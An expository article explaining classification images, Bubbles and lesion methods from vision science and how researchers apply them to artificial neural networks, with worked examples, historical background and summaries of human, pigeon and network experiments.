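# Bubbles, classification images and lesion methods applied to neural networks

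## What the methods ask, and of whom

Classification images, Bubbles and lesion studies are experimental methods for finding out how an observer recognises what is in an image. To measure a classification image, an experimenter adds random noise to a picture over many trials and works out how the noise at each place shifted the observer's answers. In a Bubbles experiment, the picture is visible only through randomly placed, soft-edged holes, and the experimenter records which visible parts go with correct answers. In a lesion study, a researcher damages part of a brain, or finds a patient whose brain a stroke or an operation has damaged, and tests which abilities have suffered. Psychologists and neuroscientists developed these methods on people and animals. Researchers now also apply them to artificial neural networks, where disabling a part is usually called ablation.

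"Observer" here means anything that takes in an image and returns a response, such as a person pressing one of two keys or a program printing a label. Borji and Lin (2019), in *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, point out that the classification-image technique suits any black box that responds to a stimulus. The response need not be deliberate. Gosselin (2017), in *Fifteen years of research in high-level vision with classification images*, a talk by the inventor of Bubbles, counts any measurable response, and cites studies in which electrical activity near the back of the brain was associated with the eye on the opposite side of a face.

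### A network as an observer

Most of these experiments use convolutional networks, a common design for recognising images. The network receives an image as a grid of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel (three in a colour image). It passes a filter, a small grid of weights, across the image. At each position it multiplies each weight by the pixel value under it and adds the products. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) gives the example of a curve detector, whose high weights lie along a curved line, so the sum is large wherever the image has a curve of that shape. The sums from all positions form an activation map, and the next layer of filters works on the maps from the layer before.

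In a trained network, the first filters look like small patches of stripes, while later layers respond to parts of objects and then to fuller features such as faces, according to the review *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020). These filters come from training rather than from an engineer's design. Training starts with weights that detect nothing in particular and adjusts them to reduce the network's errors on a large set of labelled images.

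A unit, or artificial neuron, computes a weighted sum of its inputs, and its activation is the number it outputs. In an example from Bau Lab's course page *Neuron Interpretation*, a unit with weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01 receives the values 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 from the previous layer. Multiplying each value by its weight and adding the results gives an activation of about 0.67. Another unit, with weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92, gets a total of about −3.02 from the same inputs. Its activation is 0 because a step called ReLU (for "rectified linear unit") replaces every negative total with zero.

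*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) describes the standard design, in which the last layer turns its totals into a probability for each class, and the probabilities add up to 1. The probability for a class is the network's confidence score for it. For example, a network might give "dog" a score of 0.9 and spread the remaining 0.1 over the other classes. Answers with a score of 0.9 are not necessarily right nine times in ten. An experimenter can treat the highest-scoring class as the network's response, like a key press from a human participant. The experimenter can also use the score itself, which can change even when the chosen class does not.

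### Influence, help and need

A classification image shows which places in an image influence an observer's response at all, whereas Bubbles, in its original form, measures which places help the observer respond correctly. The two sets of places can differ, a distinction Murray and Gold (2004) draw in *Troubles with bubbles*. Suppose someone is sorting photographs of faces into men and women, and a shadow that falls at random on the wall behind the sitter sways their decision. The wall belongs in the classification image because noise that darkens it will change some answers, but it does not belong in the Bubbles map because seeing it makes no answer more likely to be right.

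Lesion methods test which internal parts an observer needs to perform a task. Moore, Demeyere and colleagues (2023), in *Lesion mapping in neuropsychological research*, give this as the advantage of lesion mapping over ordinary brain imaging, which can pick out regions that are involved in a task without being necessary for it. Lesions don't show which parts of the image the observer used. If disabling forty units ruins a network's recognition of dogs, the experimenter still does not know whether the network relied on the ears or the fur. Even a perfect map showing that it relied on the ears would not identify the units involved. A part can also be necessary for a task without performing it. Researchers look for dissociations, in which damage impairs one ability and spares another, to help separate the two.

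### The linear observer

To work out exactly what a method measures, it helps to have an observer simple enough to write down. The usual choice is the linear observer, which the research literature calls the linear amplifier model. It sees one of two images, X or Y, and has to report which. As Murray and Gold set it out, the observer multiplies the brightness *I* at each image location by a weight *T* for that location and adds up the products, and a random amount *Z* joins the total:

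s = T₁I₁ + T₂I₂ + … + TₘIₘ + Z

It then compares *s* with a fixed criterion *a*:

respond X if s ≥ a; otherwise respond Y

The weights together are the template. Brightness at a place counts towards X if the weight there is positive and towards Y if it is negative, and the observer ignores places with zero weight. Lowering the criterion produces more X responses whatever the image. Ahumada (2001) notes in *Classification Image Weights and Internal Noise Level Estimation* that people classify the same image differently on different occasions. *Z*, the internal noise, stands for whatever causes this. The model is the same whether the randomness enters the total or the criterion.

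The ideal template gives the best possible performance. For two known images in white noise (an independent random value at every pixel, with the same spread everywhere), it is the difference between the images, X minus Y. Pixels where the images agree get no weight because they carry no evidence, while pixels where X is much brighter than Y get a large weight because brightness there is strong evidence for X.

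Ahumada measures how far an observer falls short of the ideal observer by its efficiency, which is the squared ratio of the observer's sensitivity to the ideal observer's. Sensitivity is the distance between the average totals for X and for Y, divided by the spread that noise gives them. Efficiency is the product of two factors. The first is the squared overlap between the observer's template and the ideal one, found by scaling both to length 1, multiplying them location by location, adding up the products and squaring the sum. The second is the share of the variance in *s* that comes from noise in the image rather than inside the observer. Low efficiency can therefore come from internal noise, as in a person with a perfect template, or from a poor template, as in a network with no internal noise.

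### Additive noise and masks

Additive noise adds a random number to every pixel. A mask multiplies every pixel by a number from 0 to 1, where 1 keeps the pixel and 0 hides it. The table shows the effect of each on a four-pixel image, with brightness measured from a grey background set to 0.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image X | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Image Y | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
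| Ideal template (X − Y) | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Observer's template | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Noise | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.1 | −0.6 |
| X plus noise | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.1 | −0.6 |
| Mask | 1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.4 |
| X times mask | 1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |

This observer uses pixel 2 well, ignores pixel 3, and gives weight to pixel 4, which is blank in both images. Without internal noise, the undisturbed images give totals of 1 for X and 0 for Y, and a criterion of 0.5 separates them. The overlap with the ideal template is one half, so the efficiency is a quarter. If internal noise supplied half the variance in the total, the efficiency would drop to an eighth.

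With the noise in the table, the total for X falls to 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 and the observer wrongly answers Y. Most of the drop comes from the noise at pixel 4, and over many trials errors like this reveal the weight on that pixel. No mask could reveal it, because pixel 4 of the image is 0 and stays 0 whatever multiplies it. The masked X gives a total of 0.7 and a correct answer. Only a mask value below 0.5 at pixel 2 could have produced an error.

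Murray and Gold prove what each method recovers from a linear observer. A classification image recovers the observer's template up to a scaling factor, here (0, 1, 0, 1). A Bubbles experiment produces a map they call the bubbles image, which recovers the observer's template multiplied pixel by pixel by the ideal template. That product is (0, 1, 0, 0) here. The result holds if the observer does not favour one response, and the soft-edged holes blur the map somewhat. If the observer had taken brightness at pixel 3 as a sign of X, the product there would be negative and the bubbles image would dip, because revealing that pixel would hurt the observer's performance. This observer ignores pixel 3, so it is missing from both maps, although it holds information that a better observer would use.

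Real observers follow the linear model only roughly. In a vernier acuity task, for example, a person judges whether two short lines are level or slightly offset. If one line never moves, the ideal template gives it no weight. Ahumada nevertheless found that the observer compared the two lines, presumably because the observer was unsure of their position. Murray and Gold add that the fixed line may help a person locate the other one, and would then appear in a bubbles image even though the rule for linear observers excludes it. In *Nonlinear features in vernier acuity*, Barth, Beard and Ahumada rejected the best linear model of such data even after fitting it to each observer separately. Murray and Gold defend the linear model as a first approximation, which seems fair for many simple tasks.

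A single unit in a neural network, before ReLU, is exactly a linear observer without internal noise, and its weights are its template. But a network with a few layers and ReLU between them is no longer linear.

### Where the methods came from

The noise method began in hearing research. In 1965 Ahumada, then a graduate student, tape-recorded the stimuli of an experiment on hearing tones in noise, hoping to find what in each sound had led the listener to report a tone, but the tones were too faint to show up in the digitised recordings. Ahumada and a colleague, Lovell, switched to computer-generated sounds and in 1971 published what were in effect auditory classification images. The first visual ones, of vernier lines, followed in 1996. Meanwhile, physiologists used the same family of techniques, reverse correlation, to map what single neurons respond to, recording the neuron's firing instead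 of an observer's answer (SPIE's *Classification images aid understanding of visual task performance and diagnosis*). In *Bubbles*, Gosselin and Schyns (2001) introduced the randomly placed holes, arguing that vision science had no unifying method for finding out which information people use to categorise the same face or scene in different ways. The lesion tradition is far older. In 1861 the surgeon Paul Broca examined Louis Victor Leborgne, who had lost the power of speech and spent 21 years in a Paris hospital (*From Phineas Gage and Monsieur Leborgne to H.M*). The best-known later case is the patient H.M., who could hardly form new memories after surgeons removed most of the hippocampus and tissue near it. Brenda Milner and colleagues inferred from this memory loss what the hippocampus does (*How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region*).

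### Why a network is the easier subject

People tire, and they are much slower than networks. In Murray and Gold's Bubbles experiment, three students completed two or three one-hour sessions of 1,200 to 1,500 trials each. At that pace, one person would need about 7,000 hours to complete ten million trials, the number Borji and Lin used for some of their classification images. Borji and Lin ran a million small noise images through a network in about two minutes on one graphics processor.

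A trained network with fixed weights and no random component also gives the same answer every time it sees the same image, so its internal noise, *Z*, is zero and the only randomness is what the experimenter adds. Ahumada had to estimate this noise in people by presenting the same noisy image twice and counting how often the two answers agreed. The essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) adds that researchers in different places can study the same network, down to the individual unit, whereas no two brains share a neuron.

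The contrast between brains and networks is greatest for lesion methods. An experimenter can set a network unit's activation to zero, measure the loss, and put the unit back. Natural damage to a brain, such as a stroke, tends to affect certain regions together. Mah, Husain and colleagues (2014) show in *Human brain lesion-deficit inference remapped* that the established way of analysing this damage therefore places functions in the wrong part of the brain. A patient may also have had undetected problems before the injury, and a brain can reorganise afterwards, whereas a network with frozen weights cannot.

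Even with easy access to a network, the experimenter must still work out what a result means. Borji and Lin trained a convolutional network that read 99.2% of handwritten test digits correctly. They showed it a million noise images, averaged the ones it assigned to each digit, and used the ten averages as templates to classify the same test digits. The templates got 25.8% right, well above the 10% expected from guessing, so they contain some real information, but they leave out most of what makes the network good at reading digits. A network with several layers can follow rules such as "a stroke here, unless there is also one there", which a template with one weight per pixel cannot represent.

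Lesion results can also mislead. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) disabled every transistor, one at a time, in a simulation of the chip from early Atari consoles and checked whether each of three video games would still start. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Some transistors stopped only one game. Engineers know that the chip's parts carry out simple operations such as addition, but someone without that knowledge might infer that there is a transistor for *Donkey Kong*. Jonas and Kording call the finding "grossly misleading", and they obtained it with complete access to a deterministic system.

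Lindsay (2022) argues in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* that neuroscientists have little evidence that their common analysis tools work, and that they should test these tools on artificial networks. In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) tested lesioning this way on a small network that plays *Space Invaders*. Silencing one unit, along with all eleven of its connections, hardly changed the score, but cutting only its connection to itself did more damage than any other single lesion. When they disabled units in many combinations, the same unit ranked as the most important in the network.

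## Adding noise to measure a classification image

The observer has to tell apart two signals, X and Y, such as a short line level with its neighbour and the same line one pixel higher. On each trial, a computer picks one of the signals, adds a new field of white noise and shows the sum. The observer answers X or Y, and the computer stores the signal, the noise field and the answer.

The task must be hard enough that the observer makes mistakes. Otherwise, the noise would have no effect on the answers and there would be nothing to map. Ahumada and Beard aimed for about 75% correct, a compromise between collecting many errors and keeping the task easy enough for a person to hold a stable template. The best way to reach that level is to increase the noise. Shortening the display also lowers performance, but in a linear observer it can do so only by worsening the template or adding internal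 noise, and neither improves the map. When observers were already at 75%, though, extra noise made them less efficient and probably did not help. An experimenter can adjust the difficulty for a network in the same way. The accuracy of Borji and Lin's digit network rose along an S-shaped curve as they increased the share of signal in the mixture, much as a person's does.

When all the trials are in, the experimenter sorts the noise fields into four classes by signal and response, and averages each class pixel by pixel. Let N_XY stand for the average noise on trials where the signal was X and the observer answered Y, and likewise for the other three. Murray and Gold define the classification image as

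C = (N_XX + N_YX) − (N_XY + N_YY)

This is the noise that went with X answers minus the noise that went with Y answers. The signals themselves don't enter into it.

The formula gives errors extra weight. Suppose the observer is right on 75% of the trials that show X. The noise averages out to zero over those trials, so the averages for right and wrong answers must point in opposite directions, and the average for errors must be three times as large because there are a third as many of them. Each error therefore changes the map three times as much as each correct answer. Ahumada chose this rule because the maps made from errors looked clearer, and admits that the choice was arbitrary at the time. A later analysis showed that the rule is close to the best one when the two signals are equally frequent and equally hard. Otherwise, the signal that appears more often, or causes more errors, should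 get more weight. Murray, Bennett and Sekuler derived matching rules in *Optimal methods for calculating classification images*.

### Why the map recovers the template

Ahumada's proof relies on the symmetry of white Gaussian noise, in which each pixel's value follows a bell curve. If each noise field with *m* pixels is treated as a point in *m*-dimensional space, the points from many trials form a round cloud, and the axes can be turned in any direction without changing its shape. One axis can therefore be aligned with the observer's template. A linear observer's total depends on the noise only through its position along that axis, so sorting the trials by response shifts the average noise along that axis and leaves it at zero along all the others. The average noise in each of the four classes is therefore a multiple of the template, positive for X answers and negative for Y answers, and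 the expected value of C is *kT*, where *T* is the template and *k* is a positive number. The signals, the criterion and the internal noise affect *k* but not the shape of the map.

An example with no signals at all shows the arithmetic. An observer with the template (2, 1, 0, −1) sees four pixels of pure noise, each with a variance of 1. Its internal noise has a variance of 3 and its criterion is 0, so it answers X when

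2N₁ + N₂ − N₄ + Z ≥ 0

The variance of this total is 4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 3 = 9, so its standard deviation is 3. The observer answers X on half the trials. The upper half of a bell curve averages about 0.8 standard deviations above the centre, so the total averages about 2.4 on those trials. The average noise at a pixel on those trials is 2.4 times the pixel's weight, divided by the variance of 9. For pixel 1, that is 2.4 × 2 ÷ 9, or about 0.53.

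| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Mean noise on X answers | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0 | −0.27 |
| Mean noise on Y answers | −0.53 | −0.27 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Difference | 1.06 | 0.53 | 0 | −0.53 |

The difference is about 0.53 times the template. Without internal noise, the standard deviation would be about 2.45 and the multiplier about 0.65, so the same pattern would stand out more. The multiplier doesn't determine the size of the weights. An observer with the template (4, 2, 0, −2) and an internal variance of 12 would have every total doubled, and so would give the same answers and the same map. These differences are expected values, and after 100 trials each measured difference would have a random error of about 0.2.

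### Tones and vernier lines

If an observer is linear, trials with signal X and trials with signal Y should produce the same template. In 1971, Ahumada and Lovell built sounds from separate frequency components and related the energy in each component to listeners' average ratings of whether a tone was present. The weights differed between trials with a tone and trials with noise alone, so the listeners were not linear. Many weights were also negative, meaning that energy at those frequencies made listeners less inclined to report a tone. A single filter tuned to the tone would not produce this pattern. Ahumada thinks the results fit several filters whose outputs combine nonlinearly.

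Ahumada was the observer for 1,600 trials of the vernier experiment. The resulting map had weights around both lines, even though the fixed line was uninformative, and it was blurrier than the optics of the eye would predict. Uncertainty about position would explain both findings, and it was the first nonlinear feature Barth and colleagues tested on such data. Classification images can also show the influence of places where both signals are blank. For example, people judging the shape of an illusory square used its illusory edges.

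The same map can fit more than one account of how the observer works. In a later vernier experiment, Beard and Ahumada asked whether people judge the tilt of the pair of lines or the position of each line. Their maps were consistent with either.

### Noise without a signal

Gosselin and Schyns (2003), in *Superstitious Perceptions Reveal Properties of Internal Representations*, left the signal out. They showed people white noise and asked them to look for the letter S, and in a second experiment for a smile on a face. The participants firmly believed that they saw these things. According to Roop, Parrell and Lammert (2023), in *A compressive sensing approach for inferring cognitive representations with reverse correlation*, each participant in the letter experiment completed 20,000 trials, and each one's map showed a clear S. This is not very surprising, because the participants knew which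 letter to look for. The maps are informative because they show the size, place and proportions of the S that each person was matching against the noise.

Few people are willing to complete 20,000 trials, and Roop and colleagues note that such experiments can take weeks per person and usually have fewer than five participants. Studies of faces therefore start from a base image, usually a blurred face, which cuts the number of trials from thousands to several hundred. *A data-driven, hyper-realistic method for visualizing individual mental representations of faces* (Albohn, Uddenberg and Todorov, 2022) describes the usual procedure. The participant sees the base face twice, once with a noise pattern added and once with the inverse of that pattern, and picks the face that looks, for example, more threatening. Averaging the chosen images gives the map. Roop and colleagues object that using a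 base image also biases the result towards whatever is consistent with that image.

A classification image may also stabilise after a small number of trials and still be inaccurate. Ueda (2025), in *Reverse correlation images and real faces*, had people memorise a face and then repeatedly choose the more similar of two noisy versions of a base face. A face-recognition network scored how closely the resulting classification images resembled the memorised face. The scores became stable after about 200 trials, but the network could not always identify the memorised face from the classification image.

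Speech researchers need fewer trials because they vary fewer things. In *Mmm whatcha say?* (2024), a study of how people hear words in a first or second language, listeners heard a recording of an ambiguous word 250 times, each time with a different random profile of pitch and speed, and chose between two words such as "pill" and "peel". The maps in *I Know You're Listening* (2025), a study of voices for robots, have only four pitch values and four speed values for a single word, and 13 of each for a phrase. One French pair was *pull* ("sweater") and *poule* ("hen"), which differ only in the vowel. In phrases, both French and English speakers heard the vowel of *pull* more often when the word was faster, and French speakers also heard it more often when the word was higher in pitch. The drawback of this method is that the experimenter has to decide beforehand that pitch and speed are the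 features that matter.

Changing the analysis can also reduce the number of trials needed. Roop and colleagues assume that a template is a mixture of a few wave patterns. They describe each noise image by how much of each wave it contains, then subtract the average for "no" answers from the average for "yes" answers, as in the ordinary method. They set all but the largest differences to zero and rebuild the map from what remains. In simulations, this needed fewer trials than the ordinary method and gave better maps. The method will give wrong maps when the template depends on many small, scattered weights. Compton, Roop and colleagues (2022), in *Stimulus whitening improves the efficiency of reverse correlation*, change the stimuli instead, by removing the correlations between their values.

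### A million noise images and a digit network

Borji and Lin gave their digit network a million images of pure noise, with no signal or base image. The network, trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, labelled most of the images 8. They suggest this may be because an 8 has a lot of structure in common with other digits. Averaging the noise images that received each label produced ten maps, and those for 0 to 7 were easy to recognise by eye. When the network was given the maps as input, it labelled nine of them correctly and labelled the map for 8 as a 2.

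These maps look more convincing than they are. Borji and Lin ran the same experiment on logistic regression, a linear classifier that has one set of weights per digit and picks the digit with the highest total. Its maps do not look like digits, but when used as templates they classified 47.6% of the test digits correctly, against 25.8% for the network's maps. A template for telling digits apart should stress the places where digits differ, so it does not have to resemble a digit. The comparison gives little support to Borji and Lin's suggestion that the network's recognisable maps may mean convolutional networks extract features as human vision does, since the unrecognisable maps capture more of what their classifier needs.

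With logistic regression, a recovered template can also be checked against the true one. The classifier's actual weights, used in the same way, scored 83.8%, compared with 47.6% for the maps. Part of the gap may come from having ten possible answers, since Ahumada's proof covers two. A noise image is labelled 3 only if 3 scores higher than the nine other classes, so the average of those images also reflects the other classes' weights.

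The maps were worse for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as frogs, birds and cars. Another million noise images produced maps that resembled none of the classes, although they still scored 23.7% when used as templates. Averaging the training photographs in each class gave 28.7%. Borji and Lin's explanation is that MNIST digits are all centred in the frame and about the same size, while the animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10 are not.

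They also tried structured noise, which is random but contains faint shapes. To make it, they described each training digit as a sum of 960 small striped patches, found 250 combinations of patches that accounted for 96% of the variation among digits, and mixed these combinations at random. Accuracy on MNIST rose to 35.5%. The CIFAR-10 version scored 21.7%, slightly worse than white noise. With images from a briefly trained image generator, about 100 were enough to produce a digit map. Structured noise needs fewer images, but it has the same drawback as a base image. Any average of it is a blend of patterns taken from digits, so it is less surprising when the map looks like a digit.

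Noise can also be so unlike a network's training images that the network's answers carry almost no information. Borji and Lin gave a million structured-noise images to networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. ResNet-152 assigned no images to 564 of the categories, and SqueezeNet assigned them all to one. The classification images computed from ResNet-152's answers identified the correct category for 0.18% of real photographs, against 0.1% for guessing. The size of the noise images probably contributed to these poor results, since they were 32 pixels wide and the networks had trained on images 224 pixels wide.

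### What an average template misses

Suppose an observer looks at two pixels and answers X if both are light or both are dark, and Y if they differ. On both X and Y trials, each pixel is light half the time and dark half the time, so its average is zero. The classification image is therefore blank, even though the observer's answers depend entirely on these two pixels. Handwritten digits differ in joint patterns of this general sort. According to *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025), the classes in MNIST can be told apart by how often groups of more than two pixels, at fixed distances from one another, are white together.

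Tolerance for shifts in position also erases the map. Suppose four pixels form a ring, and the observer answers X whenever any pixel is much brighter than the next one clockwise. Every pixel is the bright half of one pair and the dark half of another, so the two effects cancel and the average is flat. A convolutional network has some of this tolerance built in because it applies each filter across the whole image.

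Ahumada and Beard found this problem in a human observer who had to say whether a small striped patch was present in noise. With broad stripes, the patch appeared in the classification images both for trials that contained it and for trials that didn't. With fine stripes, it appeared only in the image for trials that contained it, even with 8,000 trials of data. This was probably because the observer was unsure exactly where the stripes should fall. Without a patch to fix the position, the observer would have accepted noise that resembled the stripes in several slightly different places, so the light stripes of one match would have cancelled the dark stripes of another when the noise was averaged.

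The observer's consistency was another sign that the linear model was wrong. Ahumada and Beard showed each noisy image twice. For the broad stripes, the two answers agreed on 76% of the pairs that contained the patch and 72% of those that did not. From these figures, Ahumada calculates that noise in the image supplied about 56% of the variance in the observer's total when the patch was present and 39% when it was absent. Comparing the observer's sensitivity with the ideal observer's gives a third estimate, 19%, on the assumption that the observer's template is the patch itself. All three estimates would have agreed, within sampling error, if the observer had been linear with the patch as its template.

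Murray, Bennett and Sekuler, in *Classification images predict absolute efficiency*, provide a check that needs no repeated images. They prove that a noisy linear observer's efficiency can be calculated from its classification image alone. If the prediction fails for a real observer, the map omits something important. Borji and Lin use maps as classifiers, which is a rougher version of this check, and their digit network's maps clearly fail it.

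A template can still be useful for a network that is far from linear if the feature of interest stays in one place. Borji and Lin stamped a small cross in the top-left corner of half the zeros in a training set and relabelled those images 1. The trained network classified clean digits almost perfectly but classified every stamped zero as a 1. Its classification images looked much like the earlier ones, except for a strong new spot where the cross had been. The method also revealed an H-shaped stamp that made a CIFAR-10 network label birds as cats, although the ordinary maps for CIFAR-10 don't resemble anything recognizable. Each stamp always covered the same pixels. If the stamps had moved from image to image, averaging would probably have blurred them away.

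Experimenters who expect an observer to tolerate shifts in position can describe the noise by its power spectrum, which records how much of each stripe width and orientation an image contains, but not where. Taylor, Bennett and Sekuler (2014) did this in *Evidence for adjustable bandwidth orientation channels*. Two observers chose which of two noisy displays contained a target. The target was a new piece of filtered noise on every trial, so no fixed template of pixels could match it. After 7,500 trials per observer, maps of the spectrum showed that the observers used a wider range of orientations when the target contained a wider range. Power at some orientations and stripe widths that carried no information made them less likely to choose a display.

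### Mapping a single unit

When physiologists use reverse correlation on a neuron, they average the random images that came just before it fired a spike. The result is called the spike-triggered average. A network unit puts out a number instead of spikes, so the experimenter weights each noise image *x* by the activation *y* that it produced:

STA = (y₁x₁ + y₂x₂ + … + yₙxₙ) ÷ (y₁ + y₂ + … + yₙ)

Borji and Lin point out that this estimate is unbiased only if the noise distribution is spherically symmetric, the same condition that Ahumada's proof needs. They gave a million random images to their MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks and obtained maps of oriented edges and similar features, which matched the weights learned in training. The theory predicts this match for a first-layer unit, because the unit is linear until ReLU is applied, and ReLU shrinks the average without changing its direction. In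 later layers, a unit's input has already passed through other nonlinear units, so its average can miss things in the same way as a map of the whole network.

Borji and Lin could not get maps for some units in their CIFAR-10 network because those units did not activate with ReLU. They replaced ReLU with tanh, which turns negative input totals into negative activations. This solved the problem, but the resulting maps belong to a network of a different design.

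Spike-triggered covariance can recover some of what the average loses. It measures which combinations of pixels varied more or less than usual when the unit responded, rather than which pixels were lighter. For the observer that compares two pixels, the average is blank, but on X trials the two pixels get lighter and darker together. If each pixel starts with a variance of 1, the variance rises to about 1.64 along the direction in which both get lighter and drops to about 0.36 along the direction in which one gets lighter and the other darker. Borji and Lin left this analysis for later work. It needs much more data than averaging, because a template for a 28-by-28-pixel image has 784 values to estimate, whereas the pixels have 307,720 variances and covariances.

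## Revealing random fragments with Bubbles

Gosselin and Schyns first demonstrated Bubbles with three tasks on one set of faces: identifying the person, telling men from women, and judging whether the face had an expression. They gave ideal observers the same tasks to compare the information people used with the information available in the pictures. *Understanding Visual Categorization from the Use of Information* (Bonnar, Schyns and Gosselin, 2001) describes an experiment on these three tasks step by step.

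### Making a stimulus

The first step is to split each photograph into spatial-frequency bands. Adding together stripes of different widths and orientations can reproduce any picture, and each band contains the stripes within one range of widths. Coarse bands contain broad patches of light and shade, and fine bands contain detail such as eyelashes. Bonnar and colleagues used six bands, from about 3 to 90 cycles per face, where one cycle is a light stripe plus a dark one. The stripes in each band were half as wide as those in the band before.

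They left the coarsest band visible on every trial, because an earlier study had found nothing in it that identifies a face. Each of the other five bands got its own grey mask with soft-edged Gaussian holes at random positions. The standard deviation of the holes ran from 0.13 degrees of visual angle in the finest band to 2.15 degrees in the coarsest of the five, in a picture 5.72 degrees wide, so that every hole showed about three cycles of its own band. The finer bands got more holes, so that on average the same area of the face showed through in each band. They then added the masked bands to the unmasked one. One trial might show an eye in sharp detail, a blurred mouth and very little else.

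As with additive noise, the observer has to make some mistakes, so the computer adjusted the number of holes to keep people at 75% correct. On average they needed 33 holes to identify a face, 20 to judge its gender and 15 to judge whether it had an expression. The identity figure is not directly comparable with the other two, because a random guess was right one time in ten for identity and one time in two for the other tasks.

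Bonnar and colleagues add that the adjustment keeps the method from favouring the coarse bands. If people could use only the finest band, their accuracy would drop, and the computer would add holes to every band until enough fine detail showed.

### From answers to a map

After the last trial, the experimenter adds up the masks from all the trials with correct answers and divides the result, location by location, by the sum of the masks from all trials:

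B = (sum of masks on correct trials) ÷ (sum of masks on all trials)

Each band has its own map. If the corner of the mouth was fully visible on 200 trials and the observer was right on 180 of them, its value is 0.9. If a patch of cheek was also fully visible on 200 trials and the observer was right on 150, its value is 0.75. This equals the overall accuracy, so seeing the cheek made no difference. When a location is partly visible, with a mask value of 0.4 for example, the trial adds 0.4 to the denominator, and also to the numerator if the answer was right. The division also corrects for some locations being uncovered more often than others by chance.

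If every location were equally useful, the map would be flat at 0.75. Bonnar and colleagues kept the regions that were reliably above that level and multiplied the face by them to show only its useful parts.

Researchers have since varied the method. Vinette, Gosselin and Schyns (2004), in *Spatio-temporal dynamics of face recognition in a flash*, subtracted the summed masks of wrong answers from those of right answers, which amounts to a linear regression predicting accuracy from the visibility of each location. Bubbles can also be used when there is no right answer, as in an experiment reported in *The dual nature of the human face* (2014) on what makes a computer-generated face look more trustworthy or more dominant. In the most recent version, Caplette and Gosselin (2026), in *Time²*, open the holes at random moments as well as random places, and use regression to relate each hole to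 brain activity at each later moment. They point out that an experimenter can sample any set of features this way, including the features of a deep neural network.

### Three judgements of the same faces

Bonnar and colleagues tested 45 students, 15 on each task. The pictures showed five men and five women, each with a neutral and a happy expression. All the students first learned the ten names, so that the three groups were equally familiar with the faces. Each student then completed 1,000 trials without feedback, and the analysis used the last 500.

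| Task | Parts used in the finest band | Most used frequencies (cycles per face) |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Both eyes, mouth, chin | 11.25 to 22.5 |
| Gender | Eye on the left of the image | 5.62 to 22.5 |
| Expressive or not | Mouth | 5.62 to 11.25 |

The tasks differed most in the finest band. The nose mattered less than the eyes and mouth in all three tasks. The use of coarse frequencies to judge expression fits earlier findings that people can still recognise a happy face from far away, when fine detail is lost.

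The ideal observer in this experiment stored the face pictures, looked at each stimulus through the same holes and chose the stored picture that matched best. Bonnar and colleagues gave it the average number of holes people had needed and added white noise until it was also right 75% of the time. Its maps agreed only partly with the human ones, so people were not simply using the places where the pictures differed most.

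Vinette and colleagues had ten people each identify 5,100 faces in clips lasting 282 milliseconds, during which holes revealing parts of the face opened and closed at random. The eye on the left of the image became useful about 47 milliseconds after the start, and both eyes were useful after 94 milliseconds. The ideal observer also used the eyes, but it relied even more on the sides of the face, which people hardly used. With practice, the number of holes people needed fell from 244 to 84 per clip, and their maps concentrated more on the eyes without coming any closer to the ideal observer's. One participant differed from the average, making little use of the eyes and relying on a few points along the outline of the face.

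The preference for eyes also persists with much longer practice. Lamontagne, Ledrou-Paquet and colleagues (2026), in *How does face recognition improve?*, had four people each identify the same ten faces across 12,000 trials. The eyes were the most useful part of the face in every frequency band throughout, and in the finer bands accuracy depended on them more in the last session than in the first.

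In *Applying bubbles to localize features that control pigeons' visual discrimination behavior*, Gibson, Wasserman and colleagues (2005) trained pigeons to tell happy faces from neutral ones, or men from women. The pigeons used different features for the two tasks, and in each task these overlapped with the features people had used. This is good evidence that the method works on observers who cannot follow verbal instructions, but weaker evidence that pigeons and people recognise faces in similar ways. A smile changes the mouth, so any observer who learns to tell happy faces from neutral ones will tend to look there.

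### What the map contains for a linear observer

As described earlier, a Bubbles map of an unbiased linear observer recovers the observer's template multiplied pixel by pixel by the ideal template. The full formula that Murray and Gold derived adds two blurs and two constants. With *T* for the observer's template and *D* for the ideal template, the expected map is

B = u + v × blur(blur(T × D))

Each blur spreads every value over the shape of one hole, and *u* and *v* are constants that depend on things like the observer's accuracy and internal noise.

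The observer in the earlier noise example has the template (2, 1, 0, −1). Single-pixel holes cause no blur, so if the ideal template is (1, 0, 1, 1), the pixel-by-pixel product of the two templates is (2, 0, 0, −1).

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observer's template | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Ideal template | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Product | 2 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Bubbles map | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.50 |

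The bottom row comes from an imaginary experiment. Pixels 1, 3 and 4 are half a unit lighter than grey in image X and half a unit darker in image Y, while pixel 2 is grey in both. Each pixel is visible on a random half of the trials. The internal noise has a standard deviation of 1, and the criterion is 0. If pixel 1 is visible and pixel 4 is hidden, the picture moves the observer's total one unit in the right direction, and accuracy is 84%. If only pixel 4 is visible, the total moves half a unit in the wrong direction, and accuracy is 31%. Accuracy is 69% with both visible and 50% with neither, and the four figures average 59%.

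Pixel 1 is 0.18 above that average, pixel 4 is 0.09 below it, and pixels 2 and 3 are equal to it. These differences are very nearly proportional to the product. As in the earlier four-pixel example, the map shows neither the observer's weight on an uninformative pixel (here pixel 2) nor the information at a pixel the observer ignores (pixel 3).

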